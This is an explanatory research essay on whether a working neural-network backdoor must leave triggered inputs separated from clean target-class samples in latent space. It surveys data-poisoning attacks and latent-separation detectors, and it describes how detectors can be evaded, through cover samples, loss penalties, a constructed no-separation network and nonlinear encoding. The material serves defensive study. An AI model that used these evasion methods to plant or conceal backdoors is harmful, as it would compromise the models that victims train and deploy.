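# Does a working backdoor require latent separation from clean target-class samples?

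## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean for its inputs to be separated?

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that makes the network give an attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so its owner can test it on ordinary data and notice nothing. Inside the network, though, inputs with the trigger usually form a group visibly separate from the genuine members of the class to which the backdoor assigns them. Several well-known defences depend on finding that group. It is less clear whether a backdoor could work without this separation, and the answer depends on what is being compared.

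*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the simplest kind of backdoor. The attacker picks random training images, draws a white square of three by three pixels in the bottom-right corner of each, and relabels them all as class 0. The model is then trained as usual. Class 0 is the target class, each altered image is a poisoned sample, and the image's original class is its source class. If the attack works, the model classifies any image with the square in that corner as class 0.

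An attacker can plant a backdoor with few poisoned images. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Adding 250 poisoned images to one class was enough to make the model assign close to 90% of triggered test images to that class. The trigger can also be a physical object. In *BadNets*, which started this line of research, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

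Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, counting only inputs that belong to some other class. In the notation of *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), where T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, ŷ is the model's prediction and t is the target class:

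- clean accuracy = P[ŷ(x) = y]
- ASR = P[ŷ(T(x)) = t], over inputs whose true class y is not t

The restriction in the second line matters because the model classifies genuine members of class 0 as class 0 anyway, so including them would inflate the ASR. An attacker wants a high ASR and a clean accuracy that doesn't reveal the backdoor. Gu and colleagues backdoored a handwritten-digit classifier using a single bright pixel as the trigger. Its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the attacker's label. The ASR at which a backdoor counts as working is a convention. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack with 125 poisoned images and an ASR of 63% as a success.

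### Who trains the model

Attackers differ in how much they control. In a poison-only attack, the adversary alters some of the training data and the victim trains the model. In a training-controlled attack, the adversary runs the training. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox for backdoor research, uses these names, and *BackdoorBench* (2024) makes the same distinction. *BackdoorBox* also has a category for attackers who edit a trained network directly, for instance by flipping bits in its weights. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes realistic scenarios for the first two kinds of attack. In the poison-only scenario, an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset on GitHub or Hugging Face and waits for someone to train on it. In the training-controlled scenario, a victim who lacks the computing power to train a model hires a third party who turns out to be the attacker.

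Researchers sometimes conflate an attack recipe with a threat model. Gu and colleagues considered outsourced training, where the attacker could change the learning rate or even set the network's weights by hand. But their attacks mostly just poisoned the data, so later authors treat the recipe as a poison-only attack.

How much the attacker controls matters a lot for separation. An attacker who runs the training can add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, that grows when the network represents triggered and clean inputs differently. A poison-only attacker can choose only images and labels. So even if separation were unavoidable with poisoned data alone, an attacker who controls the loss might still be able to avoid it.

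### What a latent representation is

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier as a feature extractor f followed by one linear layer. The feature extractor contains nearly all of the network and turns an image x into a list of numbers, h = f(x), called the latent representation. This list had 512 entries in the digit reader of Gu and colleagues, and 4,096 in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues. The last layer has a weight vector w and an offset b for each class. It computes the score w·h + b for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

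So the image affects the output only through h. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per entry of h, and the last layer divides this space with flat boundaries into one region per class. Researchers usually look at this last hidden layer (the penultimate layer of the network), but Tran and colleagues reported results from a slightly earlier layer because their method removed the largest number of poisoned images there.

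### Separated from what?

People often claim that triggered inputs "look different" inside a network, but they don't always compare them with the same inputs. For example, if a backdoor makes a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a sticker is present, the stickered stop signs could be compared with clean stop signs or with clean speed-limit signs.

Triggered inputs must be separated from clean inputs of the source class, as stop signs with the sticker are from stop signs without it. A clean stop sign gets a higher score for "stop" than for "speed limit", and a stickered one gets a lower score for "stop" than for "speed limit". The difference between the two scores is a linear function of h, so wherever the model gets the clean sign right and the backdoor works, a flat boundary divides the two groups, and no attacker can prevent this. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) proves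 a version of this for language models that reason in vectors instead of text. If ASR and clean accuracy are both above zero, the difference between two rows of output weights separates at least one triggered input from one clean input. The paper presents this as a result on detectability, but it covers only clean inputs whose correct output differs from the attacker's, not those for which the attacker's output is correct.

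Other work pools the clean inputs of all classes and compares triggered inputs with that pool. Gu and colleagues averaged the activity of a late layer separately over clean and backdoored traffic signs, and found three groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. Their network gave triggered signs a randomly chosen wrong label, so there was no single target class to compare them with. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) also uses one distribution for clean inputs and one for backdoor inputs, and the attacker tries to make the two distributions equal.

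The pool is a poor comparison because it contains every class, while triggered inputs all end up in one. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose ten equally common classes do not overlap in latent space, and triggered inputs have the same distribution there as clean members of class 0. Their total variation distance is 0 from class 0 but 0.9 from the pool, because nine tenths of the pool lies elsewhere. If an attacker matched the triggered inputs to the whole pool, the last layer would send them to class 0 only about one time in ten, as it does clean inputs, so the backdoor would fail.

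"Latent separation" here means a difference in the model's activations between triggered inputs and clean inputs of the target class, which in our example are stickered stop signs and real speed-limit signs. The model gives both groups the same label, so the argument from the scores does not apply. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explained why one might expect separation in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The model labels a real speed-limit sign using the features of speed-limit signs, but it labels a stickered stop sign using the features of a stop sign plus the trigger, and this difference in mechanism should show up in the activations.

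Within this comparison, studies differ in what they sample. Detectors that clean a dataset work on training images that carry the target label. *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (Xia, Niu and colleagues, 2021) used test images that the finished model assigns to the target class. The two samples can give different results if the attacker uses a weaker trigger for poisoning than at test time. Sometimes there is no obvious target class. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of speech models, included a backdoor that made the model report the speaker's age as 25, so testing for separation required a stand-in class built from speakers aged 18 to 32.

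### Ways of measuring it

The silhouette score measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the other one. If a point's average distance is a to the rest of its group and b to the other group, its score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the overall score is the average over all points. A value near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a value near 0 means they overlap. Because the score uses overall distances, a clear gap along one direction barely raises it if the points are widely scattered in every other direction.

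Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the largest difference between two groups' average values for any function in a certain family of smooth functions. If k measures the similarity between two points, the squared MMD is the average k within the first group, plus the average k within the second, minus twice the average k across them. For a suitable k, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. A raw MMD value is hard to interpret on its own, so Xia and colleagues compare theirs with the distance within the clean target class and the distance from that class to its nearest neighbour.

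Another test is a linear probe, which fits a flat boundary between samples already labelled as poisoned or clean. Qi and colleagues used a support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin. A defender couldn't run this test, because they don't know which samples are poisoned, but the labels make it far more sensitive to a difference. It can also overstate separation. When the space has more dimensions than there are samples, some flat boundary will split almost any set of points under any labelling, so the probe's accuracy needs to be measured on samples it has not seen.

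Unsupervised clustering divides all the representations in a class into groups by position alone, without labels marking which samples are poisoned. The researcher then checks whether one group contains the poisoned samples. This is much closer to a real defender's situation. Clustering succeeds only when the gap between poisoned and clean samples is large compared with the ordinary variation within the class.

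### Four detectors that assume separation

Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, takes the representations of all training samples with a given label, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction in which they vary most. The defender deletes the samples that lie furthest out along that direction and retrains. Tran and colleagues proved that this works if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance in any direction and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At a share of 5%, this guarantee requires a gap of about eleven standard deviations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the gap it requires grows as the poisoned share shrinks.

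Activation Clustering, from Chen and colleagues, reduces the representations of each class to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, a simple clustering algorithm. K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the method needs a further check for poison, such as whether one cluster is suspiciously small or whether the split has a high silhouette score (Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15).

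*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SCAn, which treats each representation as a class identity plus a variation, such as pose or lighting, that follows the same distribution in every class. SCAn estimates that variation from a small set of trusted clean data, then tests statistically whether one group or a mixture of two better explains the representations in each class.

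SPECTRE, from Hayase and colleagues, refines Spectral Signatures. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean samples with methods that tolerate some contamination, rescales the space so that clean data varies equally in all directions, and then scores outliers.

The assumption behind these methods is still in use. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) proposes a defence in which one stage relies on two latent clusters to recover clean target-class images from a set of images suspected of being poisoned.

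Such a detector can fail even when triggered inputs remain distinguishable from clean ones. Hayase and colleagues built SPECTRE because Spectral Signatures missed poisoned images. With a single-pixel trigger and between 64 and 256 poisoned images, the older method removed clean images instead, and the retrained network had a higher ASR than it would have had with no defense. In a variant with two pixels, the poisoned samples overlapped with the clean ones along the directions of greatest variation but were separate in another plane where the data varied less. Tang and colleagues added cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that the trigger worked only on images from one source class. (Qi and colleagues call such training examples regularization samples.) Tang and colleagues described the resulting representations as indistinguishable from normal ones on a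 two-dimensional plot, and Activation Clustering failed on them, but SCAn still detected the attack.

A probe's accuracy can set a lower limit on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of triggered and clean samples. Given equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. If a probe is right 90% of the time on fresh samples, TV is therefore at least 0.8, leaving aside sampling error. A probe that does no better than a coin flip sets no upper limit on TV, because some other classifier might do well.

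Qi and colleagues asked, "is the latent separation unavoidable for backdoor poisoning attacks?" They meant attacks that only poison the training data, and they built two that evaded all four detectors. A linear boundary fitted using labels for which samples were poisoned still showed a difference between poisoned and clean samples, and they left open whether poisoned data alone could ever remove that difference.

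## Does assigning triggered inputs to the target class force them apart from it?

Assigning triggered inputs to the target class does not force them apart from clean target-class inputs. The final layer separates triggered inputs from clean inputs of other classes, but it places them in the same region as clean target-class inputs and doesn't determine where in that region they lie. If triggered and clean target-class inputs are separated, the cause must be in the earlier layers and in how training shaped them.

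### What the final layer requires

The model assigns an input with representation h to the target class t when t has the highest score. In terms of the weights w and offsets b of the last layer, this means:

- (w_t − w_j)·h + b_t − b_j > 0 for every other class j

Each condition holds on one side of a flat boundary. With ten classes there are nine conditions, and the target region is the set of points that meet all nine. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* calls this the backdoor region, but by the paper's definition the region contains every point that the last layer labels as the target, including points from clean target-class images.

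A stickered stop sign that the model classifies as a speed-limit sign meets all nine conditions for that class. A clean stop sign that the model classifies correctly fails the comparison with "stop", so the two groups must differ linearly. A clean speed-limit sign meets the same nine conditions as the stickered stop sign, so assigning both to the speed-limit class does not require them to differ.

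The conditions depend on h only through nine directions, the differences between w_t and the other weight vectors. If h has 512 entries, a representation can move in at least 503 independent directions without changing any score difference, and therefore without changing the prediction or the model's confidence. Triggered inputs could be far from the clean ones or mixed in with them along those directions, and the output would be the same.

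### A worked example

Suppose h has two entries and there are two classes, a target t and a source s, with weights w_t = (1,0) and w_s = (0,1) and no offsets. The target's score is then the first entry of h, the source's score is the second, and the model predicts the class with the larger score. Let h be (4,0) for clean target inputs and (0,4) for clean source inputs.

If the trigger adds (6,0) to the representation, a source input moves from (0,4) to (6,4). The target class now scores 6 and the source class 4, so the backdoor works. But (6,4) is √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47 away from the clean target inputs, mostly because the second entry, which represents the stop sign, is still 4.

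If the trigger instead overwrites the representation with (4,0), the target class wins by 4 to 0. The backdoor works just as well, even though the triggered input has the same representation as the clean target inputs.

| What the trigger does | Result | Target's lead | Probability given to target | Distance from clean target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds (6,0) | (6,4) | 2 | 88% | 4.47 |
| Adds (8,0) | (8,4) | 4 | 98% | 5.66 |
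| Overwrites with (4,0) | (4,0) | 4 | 98% | 0 |

The last two rows matter for training because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the probability that the model gives to the training label. A poisoned sample at (8,4) and one at (4,0) therefore have exactly the same loss, although the first is far from the clean target inputs and the second overlaps them. Separation itself neither raises nor lowers the loss on poisoned samples, so if training tends to produce one kind of solution, that kind must be easier to reach.

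*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* models the trigger in real backdoors as a vector added to the image's features, which is close to the additive rows. Any change can be written this way (overwriting (0,4) with (4,0) adds (4,−4)), so the substantive assumption is that the added vectors point in roughly the same direction for most images. In the paper's experiments, moving features along the average direction raised the target class's score a lot and changed the other scores little.

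Averages over many source classes can't distinguish addition from overwriting, so that result doesn't favor addition, even though it appears to. Suppose the example had ten equally common classes, with each input scoring 4 for its own class and 0 for the others. A trigger that overwrites every input's representation with the target's would raise the target's average score by 3.6 and lower each of the other nine by only 0.4. Distinguishing the two mechanisms requires checking each source class separately to see whether its own score survives the trigger.

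### A backdoor with no separation can exist

The two-dimensional example leaves out the scatter among real members of a class. A trigger that sent every input to exactly the same point would produce identical representations, which would stand out from the scattered clean ones. To blend in, triggered inputs must match the whole distribution of the target class, including its spread.

In principle, a network can assign triggered inputs to the target class without separating them from clean target-class samples in latent space. Such a network can be built from any clean classifier with feature extractor f by adding a component that checks for the trigger. If the trigger is absent, the network computes f(x) as before. If it is present, the network generates a picture g(x) of a target-class object and computes f(g(x)) instead. The generator needs a source of variety, and it can use fine detail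 in the original image, such as the last digits of the pixel values, in place of random numbers. For example, if the target class is speed-limit signs, the network can generate different speed-limit signs for different triggered stop signs.

If the generated pictures have the same distribution as real target-class images, the representations of triggered and clean target-class inputs also have the same distribution, so the total variation distance between them is 0. Clean accuracy matches the original classifier's, except on clean images that happen to contain the trigger. The ASR equals the original classifier's accuracy on the target class. The parts are ordinary, since a few units can recognise a fixed white square and image generators are themselves neural networks. A real generator would match the class imperfectly, but the remaining gap would come from the generator's flaws, and the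 backdoor would not need it to work.

So high ASR and high clean accuracy alone don't imply latent separation, because this network is a counterexample. Proving that a backdoor requires separation would take a further assumption, such as one about the training algorithm, the poisoned data or the size of the network.

This argument does not show that training would find such a network. An attacker who runs the training could build one by hand, but an attacker who can only poison the data depends on the victim's training to produce it. Training on poisoned samples with the target label does not particularly favor discarding the source image, because the additive solution fits those labels too.

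### How distance and success rate constrain each other

The example compares single points, but the same reasoning gives limits for whole distributions. Let δ be the total variation distance between the representations of triggered inputs and those of clean target-class inputs. "The model assigns this representation to t" is an event, so its probability can differ by at most δ between the two groups. For triggered inputs that probability is the ASR, and for clean target-class inputs it is the model's accuracy on the target class. Therefore:

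- ASR ≥ target-class accuracy − δ

If the model correctly classifies 95% of genuine target-class images and δ is 0.1, the ASR is at least 85%. If δ is 0, the triggered inputs blend in perfectly and the ASR is exactly 95%, the same as the model's accuracy on the real class. Blending in therefore doesn't itself reduce the ASR, though an attack that removes separation might still lose ASR for other reasons, such as a trigger that is hard to learn.

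Likewise, the ASR can exceed target-class accuracy by at most δ. If the ASR is 99.9% and target-class accuracy is 95%, then δ is at least 0.049. A backdoor whose ASR is higher than target-class accuracy therefore needs some separation, but the required amount is small. It falls to zero if the comparison includes only clean inputs that the model assigns to the target class, which is how Xia and colleagues chose their clean samples.

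A high ASR puts no upper limit on δ. In the example, the trigger that adds (6,0) always succeeds, and its δ is 1.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, prove a bound of the same form for images. Their attacker can change training labels but not training images. A generative model finds a natural variation within the classes, such as background colour. The attacker relabels the training images that show this variation most strongly, and at test time uses the generative model to add it to other images. If the trained model fails to give the target label to a share e of images like the relabelled ones, and the total variation distance between those images and the triggered ones is ε, then the ASR is at least 1 − e − ε. On CIFAR-10 the attack reached an ASR of 97.9% and lowered clean accuracy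 by less than one percentage point.

The comparison group in this bound is the relabelled images, which don't really belong to the target class. So a backdoor is sure to work if triggered inputs resemble any group that the model reliably assigns to the target, which can be the real class or a separate cluster of poisoned samples.

The result is very different when the comparison is with clean inputs of all classes. Write δ_all for the total variation distance between triggered inputs and that pool. The same event now gives:

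- δ_all ≥ ASR − share of clean inputs that the model assigns to t

With ten balanced classes, an accurate model assigns about 10% of clean inputs to the target class, so if the ASR is 97%, δ_all is at least 0.87. The minimum is 0.96 with a hundred classes and 0.47 with two.

A distance of 0.87 means that, given equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, some classifier can tell them apart at least 93.5% of the time. One such classifier flags every input that the model assigns to the target class. It catches 97% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, which make up the entire target class. So a theorem that pools clean inputs from all classes can correctly show that every effective backdoor leaves a detectable trace and still have no bearing on separation from the target class.

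*SpecGuard* (2026) proves a related bound for language models that use a smaller draft model to propose each token (a word or piece of a word), which the main model then accepts or rejects. The probability of acceptance is 1 minus the total variation (TV) distance between the two models' predictions. A trigger lowers this probability by at least TV(clean, triggered) − 2·TV(clean, draft), where "clean" and "triggered" are the main model's predictions without and with the trigger, and "draft" is the draft model's predictions. The first term is roughly the ASR multiplied by the distance between the backdoored and normal outputs. If the ASR is 90%, those two outputs do not overlap, and the draft predictions are within 0.1 of the clean ones, the probability of acceptance falls by at least 0.7.

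The proof assumes that the trigger leaves the draft model's predictions unchanged. Like the bound on δ_all, it concerns a change in behaviour, which any working backdoor must cause. It does not compare triggered prompts with ordinary prompts whose right answer is the attacker's output.

### What the layers before the last one can do

The total variation distance between the activations of triggered inputs and those of clean target-class inputs cannot increase from one layer to the next, because each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before it. If a test on layer 5 distinguishes the two groups, anyone who can see layer 4 could compute layer 5 from it and run the same test. This result, the data-processing inequality, still holds if a layer adds random noise.

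The inequality applies to the network's whole state, meaning everything that later layers can use. Many networks have skip connections, which carry information past some layers, and a measurement inside the bypassed layers can miss that information. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a 128-layer digit classifier with a connection that skipped the first half of the network. The network learned, but their probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half. If information about a trigger took the same route, δ could be near 0 when measured only in the bypassed half and large in later layers. This would not violate the inequality, because the first measurement left out part of the state.

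The difference between triggered and clean target-class inputs is therefore greatest at the input. Stop signs with stickers look nothing like real speed-limit signs, so the total variation distance between the two groups is close to 1 there. Little of that difference remains in the predicted labels. If the ASR is 97% and target-class accuracy is 95%, the distance between the two groups' predicted labels is at most 0.05.

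A network with a working backdoor must erase nearly all of the difference between triggered inputs and clean target-class samples by the time it outputs a label. The overwriting network erases it before the penultimate layer. With the additive trigger, the difference remains until the last step, when the model reduces (6,4) to the label "target". The data-processing inequality allows both cases and rules out only representations that become identical and then diverge again.

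*FLARE* (2024) plotted 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, some clean and some poisoned, at several depths of a backdoored network. It used t-SNE, which draws points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. In an all-to-all attack, which moves each class to a different one instead of sending everything to a single target, poisoned and clean images were visibly separate in shallow and middle layers and less so in deeper ones. The bound on δ_all forces little or no separation for this attack, because triggered inputs spread across the classes much as clean ones do. But a two-dimensional plot is a weak test, and the difference could have become harder to see rather than smaller.

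A difference can also become easier to see with depth while the total variation distance stays the same or falls. Total variation measures what the best possible test could achieve, however complicated. Linear probes and clustering algorithms are much simpler, and a layer can do part of their work for them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message and its key-free decryption by unlimited computation contain the same information, but a reader can use only the decrypted text. They define the information in X that is usable for predicting Y by a family V of predictors:

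- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V can reach without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information, which processing X can never increase. Processing X can increase the difference when V contains only linear predictors.

This happens in ordinary classifiers. Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe to each stage of ResNet-50, a standard image network, to predict which of 1,000 classes an image belonged to. The probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels and 31% after the last block, falling at almost every stage in between. The later layers put information that was already in the pixels into a form that a linear classifier could use. The probes predicted image classes, not triggers, but the same thing can happen to a trigger.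 A small white square that k-means would never pick out from the pixels might produce a distinct cluster in the penultimate layer.

The reverse is also possible. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold a lot of information about a label in such a nonlinear form that a linear predictor can use little of it. An attacker could therefore defeat a linear probe without lowering δ by encoding the difference nonlinearly instead of removing it.

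### Distance between tasks

The most developed theory of how far a backdoor must depart from normal behaviour compares tasks rather than latent representations. In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022), Tang, Wang and colleagues, some of whom had earlier built SCAn, define a "backdoor distance" between the tasks that a clean model and a backdoored model learn.

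They begin by adding a condition to the usual definition of a backdoor: a benign model must not assign the triggered input to the target class. The usual definition requires only that the model give the target label to triggered inputs from other classes. A "trigger" that replaced each image with a real photograph of a target-class object would satisfy that definition, so every accurate clean model would count as backdoored.

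This condition permits the network described above, which swaps in a target-class image. That network makes the swap internally, after the attacker has supplied a stop sign with a sticker, and a benign model would still classify that input as a stop sign. The condition does require the triggered images to differ from genuine target-class images at the pixel level. A benign model assigns none of the triggered images to the target class. If it assigns 95% of the genuine target-class images to that class, the total variation distance between the two groups of images is at least 0.95. The data-processing inequality allows the backdoored network to erase that difference.

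Tang and colleagues treat a task as a probability distribution over input–label pairs. They define the distance between two tasks as the total variation distance between their distributions, which is the largest difference in average value for any function of these pairs that takes values between 0 and 1. In the backdoor task, triggered inputs carry the attacker's label and appear more often than they would naturally. A parameter β sets how often they appear and corresponds to a poisoning rate of β/(1 + β).

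Their main theorem shows that, as long as triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoor task as in the normal one, the whole distance comes from those inputs. It equals the total gain in probability, over all pairs of a triggered input and a label, from the normal task to the backdoor task. A second theorem gives its range:

- (β/Z − (1 − S)/κ)·Pr(B) ≤ distance ≤ (β/Z)·Pr(B)

Pr(B) is the probability of drawing a clean input on which the backdoor would work, and κ is how many times more common such inputs are in normal data than their triggered versions. S runs from 0 to 1 and measures how differently the two tasks distribute triggered inputs and their labels. Z is a normalising constant close to 1. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, restates the theorem with similar parameters and extends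 it to all inputs on which the backdoored and benign models disagree.

For the BadNets attack on one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, Pr(B) is 0.1. Tang and colleagues used β = 0.1 and estimated κ at about 395. The distance must then lie between 0.0097 and 0.0099 for any value of S, a calculation that doesn't involve any hidden layer. The distance is roughly equal to the share of triggered inputs in the backdoor task.

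Distance between tasks is therefore different from latent separation. Tang and colleagues estimate this distance from the models' output probabilities, but two networks can have identical outputs and different representations. In the worked example, the triggers that lead to (8,4) and (4,0) give the same probabilities and so the same estimate, but one leaves a gap of 5.66 and the other leaves none.

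Bringing a backdoored model closer to a benign one can move triggered inputs further from genuine target-class inputs. Tang and colleagues' own attack, TSA, reduces the distance between the models by training the backdoored model to be less confident about triggered inputs. One setting aims for 70% probability on the target class and 30% on the true class, which a benign model would choose. The model is still confident about genuine target-class inputs, so triggered inputs can end up further from them. In the worked example, every point with 70% on the target class is at least 2.2 away from (4,0).

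One of their lemmas bounds T², a standard statistic for testing whether two groups have the same mean, by a multiple of the squared backdoor distance. The two groups are hidden-layer activations from a benign model and from a backdoored one, not activations from triggered and clean inputs within a single model. The bound also cannot hold for every hidden layer. If you multiply a layer's activations by ten in both models and divide the next layer's weights by ten, the outputs, the backdoor distance and T² stay the same, but the bound becomes a hundred times smaller.

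In their experiments, backdoors with a larger backdoor distance were indeed easier to detect. Across six attacks and four datasets, the distance (rescaled to run from about 0 to 1) had a correlation of 0.98 with how well the best of six detectors distinguished backdoored models from clean ones. But the distance estimates are rough. For TSA on CIFAR-10, they report a rescaled distance of 0.37, while their own lower bound, with the κ they estimated, gives at least 0.53.

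The relation also weakens for SCAn and Activation Clustering, the two detectors that look for latent separation. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a different trigger for each image had a rescaled distance of 1.00, but SCAn classified models correctly only 74% of the time and Activation Clustering only 66%, where guessing would give 50%. They did only slightly worse, at 70% and 60%, on an attack designed to make triggered and clean representations alike, which had a distance of 0.67. A detector that examined model outputs caught the first attack 98% of the time.

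## How strongly do ordinary backdoors separate, and why?

Triggered inputs almost always separate from clean target-class inputs when the attacker makes no effort to prevent it, but in the last hidden layer the gap is sometimes smaller than the gap between two ordinary classes. Researchers have two informal explanations for this separation, and neither implies that a backdoor needs separation to work.

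### Six standard attacks

Qi and colleagues ran six well-known attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned samples, about 3% of the images with the target label. They trained a small network, ResNet-20, three times per attack and averaged the results. The silhouette scores compare poisoned and clean training images that carry the target label.

| Attack | What it does | ASR | Silhouette score | Poisoned samples SPECTRE removed |
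|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Stamps a small fixed patch on the image | 99.9% | 0.47 | 100% |
| Dynamic | Generates a different trigger for each image | 97.5% | 0.44 | 99.8% |
| CL | Poisons only target-class images, so every label is correct | 93.6% | 0.40 | 100% |
| ISSBA | Hides a different, invisible pattern in each image | 95.3% | 0.39 | 100% |
| TaCT | Makes the trigger work on only one source class | 96.5% | 0.29 | 100% |
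| Blend | Overlays a faint fixed picture on the whole image | 89.0% | 0.26 | 96.4% |

A score of 0.47 means that an image's average distance to its own group is roughly half its average distance to the other group. At 0.26 it is roughly three quarters. The groups are easier to distinguish than these moderate scores suggest. SPECTRE removed 225 images from the target class in each case. For Blend, about 145 of them were poisoned and 80 were clean, so it removed 96% of the poisoned images and less than 2% of the clean ones. The total variation distance between the two groups of training images is therefore about 0.94 or more, even for Blend, which has the lowest silhouette score.

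The separation does not depend on a constant pixel pattern, since Dynamic and ISSBA change the pattern from image to image and still score around 0.4. It also appears with CL, where the poisoned images really belong to the target class. Qi and colleagues plotted three more attacks, which used reflections, warping and wave patterns as triggers, and saw separate clusters each time. These attacks needed more poison, about 2% of the whole training set.

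On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned samples from the Dynamic, TaCT or Blend attacks, even though it had been the best detector on CIFAR-10. The poisoned samples were still distinguishable, because Spectral Signatures, an older method, removed between 71% and 98% of them. However, it also discarded 18% of the clean images.

### How the gap compares with the gap between classes

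Xia and colleagues measured separation on test images instead of training images and compared it with the distances between ordinary classes. They used four triggers (a patch, a faint overlay, a wave pattern and a warp) and four network architectures. Their datasets were CIFAR-10 and CelebA, celebrity faces that they sorted into eight classes by makeup, smile and whether the mouth was slightly open. They took representations at three depths, the last just before the final pooling and output layers.

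At each depth, they calculated MMD, energy distance, and sliced Wasserstein distance. Energy distance compares the average distance between points in different groups with the average distances within each group. Sliced Wasserstein distance projects both groups onto random lines and measures how far one group's points would have to move to match the other's.

To put these on a common scale, they ranked three quantities from smallest to largest:

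- the distance between two samples of clean target-class inputs
- the distance from the clean target class to the nearest other clean class
- the distance from the clean target class to the triggered inputs

The relative ordering score is the rank of the triggered inputs, averaged over the three kinds of distance. It is 3.0 if the triggered inputs are further away than the nearest other class by all three, and 2.0 if they fall between a second clean sample and the nearest other class by all three.

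Of the 96 scores, 92 (95.8%) were above 2.0 and 67 (69.8%) were exactly 3.0. Xia and colleagues correctly concluded that triggered inputs are usually further from the clean target class than the nearest other class is. But the 95.8% overstates how often this happens, because it counts scores of 2.33, which mean that the triggered inputs were furthest on only one of the three distances. When each distance is counted separately, the triggered inputs were furthest in 247 of 288 comparisons (86%).

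The exceptions are all on CIFAR-10 and are most common in the deepest layer, where triggered inputs were furthest from the clean target class in only 24 of 48 comparisons. For example, in one PreActResNet-18 with a patch trigger, the squared MMD from the clean target class at that layer was 1.11 to triggered inputs and 2.06 to the nearest other class. At the shallowest of the three layers, these distances were 0.27 and 0.16, so both grew with depth, but the distance to the nearest other class grew faster.

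On CelebA, triggered inputs were furthest in every comparison, partly because the classes are similar. Two neighbouring classes may differ only in whether the mouth is slightly open, so triggered inputs can more easily be further away than the nearest class.

The firmest result is that in all 288 comparisons, triggered inputs were further from the clean target class than a second clean sample was. In the PreActResNet-18 example, the squared MMD between two clean samples was 0.01, about a hundredth of the value for triggered inputs.

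However, the poisoning in these models was unusually heavy. Xia and colleagues used one triggered image for every ten clean ones, or about 5,000 triggered images on CIFAR-10, while Qi and colleagues used 150. Their training formula, in Xia and colleagues' case, also averages the loss separately over clean and triggered images and adds the two averages, so each triggered image counts ten times as much as a clean one. A victim who trained on a poisoned dataset in the usual way would weight all images equally, so the distances might be smaller.

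### Two explanations

Qi and colleagues describe two explanations, which they regard as heuristic and complementary.

The first explanation, attributed to Tran and colleagues, is that the trigger produces an excessively strong signal. A stop sign with a sticker still has all the features of a stop sign. To label it "speed limit", the network learns a response to the sticker strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image. Clean speed-limit signs don't produce this response, so the stop signs with stickers separate from them in latent space.

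The second explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut. It fits the poisoned samples with a rule such as "if there is a sticker, answer speed limit", which uses none of the features it needs to recognise signs. In effect it learns two unrelated tasks, and there is no particular reason for their inputs to have similar representations.

If the first explanation is right, weakening the trigger's signal should reduce the separation, but the earlier two-dimensional example suggests a limit. A weaker trigger that moved a source input to (4.1,4) instead of (6,4) would still work, but the input's distance from the clean target inputs would fall only from 4.47 to 4.00, because the second entry would still represent the stop sign. As long as the features of the source class survive, weakening the signal removes only the separation caused by a stronger signal than the backdoor needs.

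If the second explanation is right, weakening the signal should reduce separation less than linking the two tasks does. Separation should shrink when the trigger alone no longer determines the label, because the network then has to combine the trigger with the features it uses for ordinary images.

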